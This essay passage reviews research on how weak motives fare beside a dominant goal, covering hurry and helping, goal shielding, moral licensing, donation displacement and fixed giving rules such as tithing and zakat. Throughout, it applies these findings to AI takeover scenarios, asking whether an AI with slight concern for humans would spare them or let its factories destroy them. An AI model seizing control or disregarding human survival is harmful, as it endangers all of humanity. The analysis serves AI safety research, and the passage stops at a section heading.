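Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied this with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building, then walked to the building next door to record it. Some would talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after a priest has passed him by. The others would talk about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students they were late, some that the recording room was ready, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.

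On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the researchers. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered him help, if only by telling someone else about him, compared with 45% of those told that the room was ready and 10% of those who were late.

These percentages come from 40 students and correspond to five helpers out of eight, ten out of 22 and one out of ten. A mistake in the random assignment made the middle group too big. The researchers excluded seven more students who had become suspicious or for whom the procedure had gone wrong. With only ten late students, the true rate of helping among people in such a hurry could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The study is decent evidence that hurry reduces helping, but it provides little evidence of how much.

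The study is also famous for finding that the topic of the talk made no significant difference to helping, but 53% of the students who had just read the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. In a sample of 40, a difference that large could easily be either chance or a real effect. Anthony Greenwald argued in a 1975 comment that the data gave some support to the idea that the parable increased helping.

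The goal that crowded out helping was minor. The students were hurrying to finish a session that paid $1.50, and they were doing the experimenter a favour. Darley and Batson point out that some of them were therefore torn between the experimenter and the man, who both needed something from them. Those students seem to have decided not to stop, and they arrived looking anxious. Others apparently didn't realise as they passed that the man might be in trouble, although nearly all of them said he might have been when an interviewer asked them afterwards. A little more concern might have persuaded the students who decided against stopping, but it might not have affected those who never saw that they had a decision to make.

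A few students refused to leave the man and wanted to take him for coffee or tell him about Christ, though he kept saying that he only needed to rest. Their behavior is at least a small human precedent for Soares's worry that an AI would help people in ways they hadn't asked for.

Later research on time pressure is contradictory. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion*, a 2025 paper on children's helping, cites some studies in which rushed adults cooperated more and others in which they became more selfish. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* reports that when several laboratories repeated a well-known experiment of this kind, about 65% of participants did not keep to the time limits, and the result depended on whether the analysis included them. But these experiments limit how many seconds people have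 to make a choice in a game, whereas the seminary students had time to choose and would have been later for something else if they had stopped.

In *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help*, participants who recalled an occasion when giving someone their time hadn't felt like losing it were more willing to help a friend than those who recalled an occasion when it had. Part of the effect of being busy on helping may therefore come from how people think about their time.

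### How one goal suppresses others

What psychologists call *goal shielding* may explain why some of the students failed to see a man in need. A person who is pursuing one goal suppresses others that might compete with it. When something brings to mind a goal she is committed to, competing goals become harder to think of, so she is less likely to notice chances to pursue them and more likely to carry on with what she is doing. *Internal security vs. external options*, a 2025 paper on workplace behaviour, describes this process as largely automatic. Helping strangers is usually an ideal rather than a necessity, and the paper adds that people are more likely to suppress goals they regard as ideals than those they regard as necessities.

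The main evidence comes from six studies in *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002). In the basic method, participants named some of their own goals. A computer then flashed a word for one of these goals, too briefly for them to read it consciously, and measured how quickly they recognised words for the others. They were slower than after a neutral word, especially if they were strongly committed to the flashed goal. People who suppressed alternatives to a goal more strongly also did better at pursuing it, which suggests that suppression is useful and that a capable agent might do a lot of it.

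Suppression was stronger when the competing goal served the same larger purpose as the main one, and weaker when it helped with the main one. If the founder sees her company as her way of doing good, she may be especially likely to forget other ways, such as her donations, but she is more likely to remember them if they bring the company good publicity. People can also avoid the conflict by finding a single activity that serves several goals, the subject of *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Kopetz, 2007). That preserves a weak motive only while acting on it also serves other goals, and helping humans might not serve any of an AI's other goals.

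The measured effects are small. Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, asked students to press the space bar whenever they had recognised one of three words, such as peach, melon and mango. The 71 students in the analysis took an average of 30 milliseconds longer to recognise the names of other fruits, which were more likely to distract them, than the names of animals (698 versus 668). Students who slowed down more on the other fruits were quicker to press the space bar for their three words. More recently, *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* found that participants located a symbol of the goal they were pursuing faster and more accurately than symbols of other goals. The difference in accuracy grew the longer they had pursued the goal.

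Being 30 milliseconds slower to recognise the word "grape" is very different from walking past a groaning man. The same process might cause both, but none of these experiments shows that it does.

There is also reason to be careful about the findings themselves. The FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* page lists attempts to repeat studies from the journal that published both the hurry experiment and the six shielding studies. Some of these attempts succeeded and others failed, including one that repeated a 2008 study by Koo and Fishbach on how progress towards a goal affects motivation. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, tried to repeat a study in which people who had written about a conflict between two of their goals spent longer browsing books if the task was described as work and less time if described as leisure. The replication failed,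 and Data Colada concluded that the original study could not have detected such effects even if they existed.

Psychologists disagree about the mechanism too. Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022), in *Whither Inhibition?*, argue that researchers still disagree about what inhibition is after a century of debate, and that the field should stop treating it as a process. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) proposes that suppressed goals are an example of a known memory effect, in which recalling one thing makes related things harder to recall. Which account is right makes no difference to the person in the doorway, but it might matter for AI, since an artificial mind could lack this feature of human memory and still have to decide what to attend to.

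### One need above the rest

Goal shielding is usually temporary, but Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2020), in *On the psychology of extremism*, apply the idea to people who organize their lives around one thing. People normally try to satisfy all their basic needs, and each need limits how they satisfy the others. Someone who is moderately hungry wants food that is also safe and pleasant. If one need becomes strong enough, it suppresses the rest, and the person does things that the others would have ruled out. Kruglanski and colleagues call this *motivational imbalance* and use it to explain extreme diets, dangerous sports, infatuation, addiction and political violence.

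The same state can produce extraordinary generosity. In *Living on the Edge*, Moskalenko and Kruglanski (2025) argue that whether it leads to greatness or catastrophe depends mostly on the person's goal.

Some of the best evidence comes from animals. Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues found in 2014 that hungry fruit flies accept food with more bitter contaminants, because their taste neurons become more sensitive to sweetness and less sensitive to bitterness. Hunger therefore changes how the food tastes to the fly, as well as how much the fly minds the taste. The evidence about human lives is weaker. *Ambition and extreme behavior* cites research in which workaholics were less satisfied with their family, friends and community, but unhappiness at home could also lead people to overwork. The theory also risks being circular. If the only sign that a need is dominant is that the person neglects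 everything else, that neglect can't also be evidence for the theory.

If Kruglanski and colleagues are right, a dominant goal can remove restraint as well as generosity. That would weaken Greenblatt's galaxy example, which relies on restraint. A founder whose company is about to fail might stop giving to charity and also start lying to her investors.

Few people stay in this state for long, however. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues say in *To the Fringe and Back* that imbalance is hard to sustain, which is why extreme behaviour is rare. According to *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, it is typically brief in animals, but violent extremists can keep it up for years with the help of a persuasive story and the approval of people they trust. People regain balance largely because neglected needs, such as sleep, become painful, but concern for strangers isn't obviously a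 need of that kind.

### How a weak motive gets its turn

Weak motives do better in *The Dynamics of Action* (1970) by the psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch. In their theory, every wish to do something is a tendency with a strength, *T*, which changes over time. Cues in the person's surroundings raise it at a rate *F*. Acting on the tendency uses it up at a rate *cT*, where *c* depends on how satisfying the activity is. Leaving aside a term for resistance to acting, the strength changes as follows:

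while she acts on it: dT/dt = F − cT

while she does something else: dT/dt = F

At any moment, she does whatever she has the strongest tendency to do. Suppose the founder's tendency to work has an *F* of 10 per hour and a *c* of 0.5. While she works, that tendency settles at 10/0.5, or 20. Her tendency to do something for strangers has an *F* of only 0.1 per hour, but it keeps rising as long as she ignores it. Starting from zero, it reaches 20 after 200 hours, and she turns to it. If it rose half as fast, she would take 400 hours. She takes longer to act on a weaker motive, but she eventually does as long as its *F* is above zero.

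In the long run, the theory also predicts how she will divide her time. The two tendencies stay at about the same strength only if the fraction of time she gives to strangers is

(F₂/c₂)/(F₁/c₁ + F₂/c₂)

where 1 stands for work and 2 for strangers. If *c* is the same for both, this is about 1%.

Under goal shielding, a neglected goal becomes harder to think of, whereas in Atkinson and Birch's theory it becomes harder to ignore. Both could be true, because *F* depends on cues. A founder so absorbed in her company that nothing reminds her of strangers has an *F* of zero for helping them, so her tendency to help does not change.

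Atkinson and Birch's followers explored the theory largely through computer simulations, so there is little evidence for it. Research on unfinished goals offers some support. Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) note in *Consider It Done!* that people keep thinking about goals they haven't met, but they found that making a plan can stop this. The founder could therefore stop thinking about giving once she plans to do it in December, even though nobody has received anything yet. Hunger builds up when people ignore it, but there is little sign that people who haven't helped anyone for a month feel a growing urge to do so.

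### Why pigeons sometimes divide their choices

Richard Herrnstein (1961) found a similar division of effort in pigeons. Each bird could peck at two keys, and each key supplied food on its own irregular timer. The birds divided their pecks in proportion to the food they got from each key. With *B* for the number of pecks and *R* for the number of rewards, this is the *matching law*:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

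If one key gives 30 rewards an hour and the other 10, a pigeon makes about 75% of its pecks on the better key and 25% on the worse one.

Visiting the worse key makes sense for the pigeon because once the timer there has run out, the reward stays available until the next peck. The longer the bird stays away, the more likely its next peck there is to be rewarded. A pigeon that never tried the worse key would miss ten rewards an hour, but by pecking it just once a minute, it would collect about nine of them.

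The result is different if each peck has a fixed chance of producing a reward. Suppose that chance is one in 20 on the better key and one in 40 on the worse key, however long the bird has stayed away from either. In experiments by Herrnstein and Donald Loveland in 1975, pigeons facing such choices mostly settled on the better key. This still satisfies the matching law, since a key that gets no pecks provides no rewards, but the weaker option's share is zero, as in a corner solution.

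Like food on a timer, many of the founder's chances to help become available while she is doing something else. If she ignores her messages for a month, a few easy and valuable favours may be waiting, such as introducing a former employee to someone who is hiring. Checking occasionally takes little effort and lets her do most of the good available. A galaxy is more like a key with a fixed chance of delivering food. If each galaxy serves an AI's main goal as well as the one before, the AI gains nothing by turning to humans from time to time, so the case for giving them a small share has to come from the shape of its preferences.

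Animals usually choose the worse option slightly more often than strict matching predicts. In 1974 William Baum described this by setting the ratio of choices equal to the ratio of rewards raised to a power, often about 0.8. An option that provides 1% as many rewards as its rival would then get about 2.5% as many pecks. This gives some hope that weak motives still affect behaviour, but nobody has tested the pattern for options a billion times worse, and the experiments had animals choose between two sources of the same food rather than between their own interests and another's.

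### What very busy people do with their time

For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked 27 chief executives of large companies for three months each. Assistants recorded what each executive did, day and night, in 15-minute units. The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average, including on 79% of weekend days and 70% of holidays. But they also slept about 6.9 hours a night, exercised about 45 minutes a day, and had about two hours a day to relax. They spent around half of their waking time outside work with their families.

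Work took about 37% of the executives' week and sleep about 29%, which left roughly 57 hours. So even in a very demanding job, the dominant goal took well under half of the week. That doesn't tell us much about their weak motives, because family and sleep aren't weak motives, and exercise may help them do the job. These executives had also volunteered for a study of time management by Harvard professors, so they may have been unusually careful with their time.

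Work doesn't seem to crowd out volunteering among ordinary people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that 26% of full-time workers volunteered in the year to September 2015, compared with 23% of unemployed people and 21% of people neither working nor looking for work. Part-time workers volunteered most, at 31%. People with jobs differ from people without them in age, health and education, and they probably meet more people who ask them to volunteer. Still, if lack of time were the main obstacle, we would expect unemployed people to volunteer more than they do.

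### Priorities too small to remember

In Redwood Research's notes on takeover, Greenblatt argues that people and organisations often fail to act on tiny priorities that need few resources, partly because of transaction costs. These are the costs of getting something done beyond the thing itself, such as the time spent deciding. If a founder earns $200,000 for 4,000 hours of work, a minute of her time is worth about 83 cents, so spending a minute deciding whether to give someone 50 cents would cost her more than the gift. A billionth of her working year is about a seventieth of a second, which is too short to consider the question at all.

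Greenblatt considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about keeping humans alive, know this, and never get around to acting on it. He suggests that an AI running a massive industrial expansion might be better able than people to act on such weak motives.

Todd Rogers and Katherine Milkman tested something close to a very small priority that takes little effort to act on in *Reminders Through Association* (2016). Students who had finished another study could have the researchers give $1 to a food bank, at no cost to themselves, by picking up a paper clip when they collected their payment. 42% did. When the researchers had told students in advance that a small elephant figure would be by the paper clips, 74% did. The elephant didn't make the task easier or the donation larger, so most of the difference must have come from forgetting.

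People also forget things that benefit themselves. In a 2011 study by Milkman and colleagues, an employer sent its workers letters about free flu vaccinations. About 33% of those who received an ordinary letter got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose letter also prompted them to write down a date and time.

Reminders can backfire when people would rather not think about a request. Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert found in 2018 that reminders from a Danish charity increased donations but also led many more people to leave its mailing list. Some of those who left presumably cared a little about the cause but would no longer get reminders.

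Greenblatt's remark that people basically never do these things well is therefore too strong for a small task that someone has just explained to them. The food bank lost perhaps two-fifths of what it might have received because students forgot, but it received the rest. The students had heard about the paper clips within the past hour or so, though, and people get no such explanation of most tiny priorities. An AI planning to boil the oceans would probably notice the eight billion people living on Earth, especially if they were trying to stop it.

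Organisations can make a small priority somebody's job. NASA has a planetary protection officer, whose work includes keeping spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to Mars. This is only a partial exception to Greenblatt's remark, which was about priorities unrelated to an organisation's other work. NASA has a practical reason to keep Mars clean, because microbes from Earth could ruin its search for life there.

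## Whether one good deed reduces the next

A student who picked up the paper clip gave a food bank a dollar, and may then have felt that he had done enough and could ignore the next request. Psychologists call this *moral licensing*, a proposed effect in which doing a good deed makes a person feel freer to behave worse afterwards.

If licensing is strong, it caps the share that a weak motive can get. Suppose the founder mainly wants to feel that she does something for strangers, and giving $3,000 a year to the food bank is enough for that. If another donor offers to add ten dollars to every further dollar she gives, another $3,000 from her would do eleven times as much good as the first, but she already has the feeling she wanted. Having helped satisfies her motive, however much need remains. An AI with a motive like this might preserve one village of humans and let its factories destroy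 the rest, even if saving everyone took only a billionth of its resources.

### Credits, credentials and consistency

In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trace the oldest explanation of licensing, *moral credits*, to Mordecai Nisan's 1990 work. On this account, a good deed raises a person's opinion of herself. Once that opinion is above the level at which she feels comfortably moral, she can act selfishly without feeling like a bad person. A misdeed lowers her opinion of herself, and she makes up for it by doing something good. If the founder is comfortable with one good deed a month and does two in March, she skips April. Her long-run average stays at one a month, no matter how many chances she gets to help.

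This would limit how little good she does as well as how much. Ferguson and colleagues combined 132 results on what people do after behaving badly, and found that these people did somewhat more good than people who hadn't behaved badly. But a steady average is useful only if the agent can make up for its lapses, and an AI could not make up for exterminating humanity.

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) proposed the other explanation, *moral credentials*, in which a good deed changes how a person interprets what she does next. A manager who has just promoted a woman may feel she has shown that she isn't sexist, so turning down another woman can't be sexism. She thinks she is doing nothing wrong, rather than drawing on a balance to cover a wrong. Credentials don't run down with use, so a single token act could in principle excuse any number of later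 ones.

The two accounts also predict licensing in different situations. Under the credentials account, a good deed should license a later act only when that act is ambiguous and belongs to the same area of life, because promoting a woman is no excuse for stealing. Under the credits account, a good deed can license even a clear misdeed in a different area, although people may hold back if the misdeed would make them look like hypocrites.

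Many older theories in psychology predict *moral consistency*, in which one good act makes the next more likely. People partly work out what they are like from what they have done, so the founder might give to the food bank, conclude that she is generous, and give again. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, a caller asked some housewives a few questions about household products. The caller later asked if a group of men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had not been called before.

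*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of both effects, found that people were more likely to stay consistent with a good deed when they thought abstractly about how it reflected their values, and more likely to treat it as license to do less good when they thought concretely about what they had done. This is plausible for the founder, who may feel she has done enough after filling in the December form, but not after thinking about why she gives. But Ferguson and colleagues, who compared far more studies, concluded that no existing theory readily explains when each effect appears.

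### Monin and Miller's experiments

Monin and Miller divided 200 Princeton students into three groups. The first group marked five blatantly sexist statements about women, such as "Most women are not really smart", as right or wrong. The second marked the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and the third marked none. All the students then imagined running a small cement company and needing someone to negotiate with foremen and building contractors. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant that it suited men much better.

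Students who could reject the blatant statements gave an average rating of 4.8, compared with 4.3 in the "some women" group and 4.5 among those who saw no statements. The whole difference came from the men. Women averaged about 4.4 in every group, perhaps because the blatant statements annoyed them. The blatant wording made no difference among another 39 men who only rated how ambiguous the statements were, so the chance to reject sexism seems to have been what mattered.

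In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. Monin and Miller made one applicant clearly the best and varied whether that applicant's photograph showed a white woman, a black man or a white man. Students who had been able to choose the woman or the black man were afterwards more willing to say that the cement job suited a man, or that a job in a racist police force suited a white officer (4.8 against 4.4).

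Choosing the best applicant required no generosity, but the students seem to have treated it as proof of their good character. If people generally do this, an act that helps nobody could satisfy a weak motive.

The third experiment tested whose opinion the students cared about. Some gave their second answer to a new experimenter who didn't know whom they had chosen for the consulting job. They favoured a white officer about as much as did students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9), and more than did students without credentials (4.2). Monin and Miller inferred that credentials reassure people about themselves as well as impressing others. But only 30 students took part, about ten in each group.

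These experiments measured students' opinions about imaginary jobs, not whether they gave money away, and the averages moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Monin and Miller also thought that credentials made people more comfortable saying what they already believed, without making them want to discriminate more. Licensing of this kind removes an inhibition rather than using up a wish to help.

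Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues came closer to measuring generosity in 2009. They had 46 students write a story about themselves using either kind, unkind or neutral words, then asked how much they would give to charity, up to $10. The averages were $1.07 after kind words, $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after unkind ones. If those figures were typical, feeling good about oneself would reduce donations by more than half.

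### What happened when others looked again

In 2015 the evidence as a whole still looked fairly good. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 comparisons with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.31. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.31 means that if we picked one person who had done a good deed and one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Researchers would need hundreds of participants to detect such a small difference reliably, but the average study in the meta-analysis had about 80.

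Blanken and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. This suggests *publication bias*, meaning that studies are more likely to be published if they find an effect. Their selection of results may have inflated the average further. When a study had predicted licensing under one condition but not another, they usually left out the second condition. Ferguson and colleagues object that this removed many of the results least likely to show licensing.

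Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for the missing studies. They started from a newer and larger collection of results and fixed several errors in it, including an effect of about 0.5 recorded as more than 3. With those errors fixed, the average effect was 0.27.

They then corrected for the possibility that unconvincing results go unpublished, using two methods. Small studies need large effects to look convincing, so if journals favour convincing results, the small published studies will show larger effects than the big ones. The first method extended that trend to an imaginary study of perfect precision and gave an effect of −0.05, or essentially nothing. The second estimated how likely studies with unconvincing results are to go unpublished, adjusted for it, and gave 0.18. At 0.18, the person who had done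 the good deed would behave worse than the one who hadn't about 55% of the time.

The first method can overcorrect. But Kuper and Bott had reasons to think the second corrected too little, and its estimate was also close to zero when they allowed for journals favouring results that narrowly miss statistical significance as well as those that reach it. I think they are right to conclude, cautiously, that the average effect is very small and may not exist.

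Large replications of the original studies support the same conclusion. Blanken and colleagues failed three times, with 801 participants in all, to reproduce the results of Sachdeva's study. Another team tried three times, with 1,274 participants, and failed to show that buying environmentally friendly products makes people cheat. When many laboratories repeated one of Monin and Miller's experiments with 3,134 participants, they did find licensing, but the effect was 0.15 standard deviations, down from 0.87 in the original. This lowers the chance that a person with credentials shows more bias than a person without them from about 73% to 54%.

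These teams chose which studies to repeat, and they may have picked ones they already doubted. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, avoided this by drawing studies at random from the field. They repeated the studies online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but in 8% of the 25 new ones. Of the new findings, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed no clear effect either way. Three of the five findings of consistency involved charitable giving.

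Two came from one earlier paper, *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* (2020), by Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay. Ferguson and colleagues report that people in that experiment who had recalled a good deed donated more than people who had recalled a bad or neutral one.

### Doing less good and doing more harm

Someone who has just given to charity might refuse the next collector, or she might cheat on her expenses. Most of the research treats both as moral licensing, but only the refusal would show that giving once makes people less generous afterwards.

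Ferguson and colleagues separated them in a meta-analysis of 217 results from 31,242 participants, including studies that had not set out to look for licensing. A good deed reliably led to worse behaviour in studies that measured bad acts, such as cheating, where the effect was 0.25, but not in studies that measured good acts, such as donating. They found reliable consistency only in experiments like Freedman and Fraser's, where people who had agreed to a small request for help were more likely to agree to a larger one. The effect there was 0.44, which means that if we picked one person who had first had the small request and one who had not, the first would be more helpful about 62% of the time.

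This is fairly encouraging evidence that a weak wish to help would last, although some of the consistency may come from social pressure, since it is awkward to refuse someone you have just helped. The evidence is less encouraging about restraint, which Greenblatt's galaxy example relies on, because good deeds seem to weaken people's reluctance to do wrong, if they weaken anything. Still, this literature has so much publication bias that the true effect could easily be smaller than 0.25, and nobody has shown that a donation makes people more willing to do something terrible.

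John List and Fatemeh Momeni found licensing of this sort among people doing a real job. They hired more than 3,000 workers online and told some of them that the firm gave money to charity. About 20% more workers cheated the firm or neglected the work when they were told this. The effect was stronger when the firm said it donated on the workers' behalf, which fits licensing, because those workers could count the good deed as partly theirs.

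The workers had not chosen to donate, and they gave up nothing. An AI might similarly treat something its developers did for humanity as its own contribution, though that is speculation. A simpler explanation for some of the cheating is that workers thought a firm with money to give away could have paid them more.

### Whether licensing needs an audience

Rotella, Barclay and two colleagues later suggested that so many replications failed because researchers had moved their experiments online, and people may license themselves mainly in front of others. Someone who has shown an observer that she is good can behave a little less well afterwards and still keep her reputation. Rotella, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* by sorting 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants, according to whether anyone could see what the participants did.

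The effect was 0.65 when an observer was clearly present and 0.13 when participants were unobserved. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.51 and about zero. At the corrected values, an observed person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than an observed person who hadn't about 64% of the time. Without an observer, the two would behave about the same.

The figure for observed people comes from only 11 results and 546 participants, and after the correction it could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8. The experiments also differed in many ways besides observation. Rotella and colleagues found no sign that licensing was stronger for ambiguous acts or for acts in the same area of life, which is a problem for the credentials account. Monin and Miller's third experiment doesn't fit the reputation account well, since the second experimenter knew nothing of the students'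 credentials, but with only 30 students it is weak evidence. List and Momeni's large study is a bigger problem for the reputation account because their workers were at home on their own computers, though they weren't entirely unobserved, since an employer would receive their work.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, people give less when nobody is watching, but what they give doesn't make them feel entitled to give less next time. An AI that answered to nobody would have no reputation to build up and then draw on, so licensing would be one of the less likely ways for its weak concern for humans to fail.

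### Whether a new gift displaces others

Most licensing experiments last less than an hour. A motive's share depends more on whether someone who gives $100 to an unexpected cause later takes that $100 out of her other giving. Her *displacement rate* is the fraction of a new gift that comes out of other gifts. The rate is 100% if she has a fixed moral budget, a set amount of good she is willing to do. It is zero if the gift comes entirely out of her spending on herself, and negative if giving once leads her to give more to other causes too.

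Disasters are useful for measuring whether one donation reduces others because they create needs that donors didn't plan for. In *Lift and Shift*, Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied six major disaster appeals in Britain, using records of people who gave through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. The appeals increased total donations, and other charities received no less overall in the following months.

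Account holders pay money in for charity before they decide who should get it, so they are the donors we would most expect to have a fixed budget for giving. Even so, the appeals didn't simply move money from one charity to another. But people who open such an account are unusually committed donors, and they may be more willing than most to add money to it when something terrible happens.

Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx (2021) asked the same question about Americans in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, using tax data on giving after deadly tornadoes. They looked at postal areas more than 20 miles from a tornado's path to avoid counting people whose own homes or incomes had suffered. Households there together gave over $1 million more for each person the tornado killed.

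Charities based in the same areas didn't lose donations. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a loss to those charities of more than about $16 for each extra $100 that people gave because of a tornado. A fixed budget would imply a loss of the full $100. Donors could also have cut their gifts to charities elsewhere, which this comparison would miss.

However, David Reinstein (2011) followed American households over several years and found signs that the larger donors gave less to some causes when they gave more to others. These donors may be closer to a limit they have set themselves, or may think harder about where their money goes. Reinstein's method relies on ordinary changes in giving, which can happen for many reasons, so I give more weight to the disaster studies, where we know what prompted the new gifts.

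### How far a fixed moral budget holds up

Most donors don't seem to have a strictly fixed budget for giving. When a new need appears, most of what people give to it is money they wouldn't otherwise have donated, so a weak motive can temporarily draw resources from the rest of a person's life. Giving that averages 1% of income therefore doesn't mean that people refuse to give more.

The evidence is much weaker on whether there is a higher limit. A tornado might raise a household's giving from 1% of its income to 1.01%, but we learn little from that about what the household would do if the need were a hundred times greater or never ended. Disaster appeals also come with pictures of the victims and a number to call. Donors who respond generously to one disaster after another may still do nothing about a permanent problem that is never in the news, and an AI's decision to spare humans would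 be permanent.

People can also cut back on good deeds that tax returns and charity accounts don't record. For example, someone who gives to a tornado appeal may feel excused from visiting a lonely neighbour. The licensing experiments suggest that such effects are small on average, but few tracked ordinary kindness for more than an hour.

One gift to a disaster appeal therefore probably won't reduce what the founder gives the food bank. A token gift could still be all she ever wants to give, and the averages can't rule that out for any particular person. If so, she won't give a larger share when helping becomes cheaper, and neither would an AI whose slight concern for humans was really a wish to have done something for them.

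## Whether separate budgets and pledges protect a weak motive

A fixed budget for giving may stop a person from giving more when a need grows, but it can also stop her from giving less. If the founder has decided to give the food bank $4,000 a year, she doesn't ask in a tight month whether her company could use the money better. Many people keep up a minor commitment this way, with a rule, a separate account or a promise. They keep such a *compartmentalized commitment* apart from their other decisions, so they rarely weigh it against their dominant goal.

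### Money with a label

The economist Richard Thaler argued that people treat money differently depending on where it came from and what they plan to do with it, even though in standard economic theory every dollar is worth the same. He called this *mental accounting*. The St. Louis Fed's *How Mental Accounting Shapes Our Financial Choices* explains that people think of some money as "rent money" and other money as "fun money" or "gift money".

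In a 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre where a ticket costs $10. Among those told to imagine they had lost a $10 note on the way, 88% said they would still buy a ticket, compared with 46% of those told to imagine they had lost a ticket they had already paid for. Both groups were $10 poorer in the scenario, but the second group seem to have counted the loss against their budget for the evening.

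Labels like these can keep a weak motive funded. Suppose the founder values a dollar given to a stranger 30% as much as a dollar for her company, and the company can always use more. If she puts each dollar to the use she values most, she never gives anything, just as the shopper never buys apples. But if she follows a rule of giving 2% of her income without comparing the two uses, she gives every year.

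| Income | Gift if she compares every dollar | Gift under the 2% rule | Cost of the rule by her own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0 | $4,000 | $2,800 |
| $300,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $4,200 |
| $20 million | $0 | $400,000 | $280,000 |

She cares about strangers the same amount in both cases, with a weight of about 23% (0.3/1.3). An economist who assumed that shares equal weights would estimate that weight at zero in the first case and 2% in the second.

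The last column shows the 70 cents she loses, by her own values, on each dollar she gives. So something other than concern for strangers must keep her to the rule. She may hate breaking her word, or find it tiring to argue with herself every month. Avoiding that has to be worth $2,800 to her now, but $280,000 in the year she sells her company. If her attachment to the rule doesn't grow with its cost, she will drop it when she becomes rich.

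People can also divert money they have set aside. In a 1999 review, Thaler described a finance professor who set himself a target each year for his gift to the United Way, an American charity. Whenever something annoying happened to him, such as a speeding ticket, he subtracted the cost from the gift. He had labelled the money for charity, but he used it to insure himself against bad luck.

### Giving at a fixed rate

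Religions have used fixed rates of giving, such as the tithe (a tenth of a person's income), for thousands of years. In a Lifeway Research survey of American Protestant churchgoers, 77% said that tithing is a biblical command that still applies, and most said they gave at least 10% (Outreach Magazine, *Tithing Trends and Methods*). Among those with evangelical beliefs, 85% said the command still applies (Lifeway Research, 2023).

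Far fewer seem to obey it. Grey Matter Research asked 1,008 evangelical Protestants in 2025 about their giving to church and charity over the previous year. It counted anyone who gave at least 8% of their income as a tither, to allow for mistakes in estimating percentages. *‘Almost Nobody Is Tithing,’ Grey Matter Finds* (Chandler, 2026) reports that only 9% qualified and 27% had given nothing. Those who gave donated 3.05% of their income on average, down from 3.96% in 2020. The Lifeway survey covered only churchgoers, who give more than other evangelicals, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between "most" and 9%. Some churchgoers probably say they tithe because they think they should.

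Latter-day Saints seem to come much closer to the rule. After talking to several bishops, Dahl and Ransom estimated in *Does Where You Stand Depend on Where You Sit?* (1999) that about two-thirds of members who regularly attend church tithe. Members meet their bishop once a year and declare whether they have paid in full. The church doesn't spell out what counts as income, though, so members could shrink their tithe by defining income narrowly.

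Dahl and Ransom surveyed 1,200 Latter-day Saints in Utah by telephone. People who had received a large gift or inheritance were about as likely as others to say that such money should be tithed, and the same was true of people who had invested in shares or been unemployed. The one clear exception was homeowners, who were less likely than renters to say they would tithe the profit from selling a home. Self-interest had more influence where the rule was ambiguous, and people who avoided asking for advice about the rule had a narrower view of what to tithe.

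This suggests that people who accept a clear rate don't constantly look for ways around it. But the questions were hypothetical, fewer than half of the eligible people took part, and Dahl and Ransom couldn't tell which participants actually tithed. Believers also think God would know if they cheated, so tithing is poor evidence for how an agent would behave if it thought nobody was watching.

Zakat, one of the five pillars of Islam, is an annual payment of about 2.5% of a person's wealth. The rich owe much more under a rate on wealth than under the same rate on income. A family with an income of $80,000 and savings of $400,000 would owe $10,000, or 12.5% of its income. If the 400 richest Americans had given 2.5% of their $6.6 trillion in 2025, the total would have been $165 billion, about five times what they added to their lifetime giving that year. This comparison is rough, since zakat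 doesn't apply to every kind of wealth. Among American households, giving usually falls as a share of wealth when fortunes grow, and a rule like this would also prevent that.

There is little good evidence on how many people pay zakat, and studies of actual payments are scarce, according to ICTD, a research centre that studies tax in poorer countries. It helped to survey 7,500 Sunni Pakistanis in 2024, and the main finding is the title of the resulting factsheet, *Zakat Payments in Pakistan Exceed State Social Protection*. A rule that most people follow privately can evidently move a lot of money. However, *Enhancing zakat compliance through good governance* reports that official institutions collect much less zakat than researchers estimate they could, even in countries that regulate it, such as Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Because many Muslims give zakat directly to people in need, that gap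 doesn't show how many fail to pay.

### Promising money before it arrives

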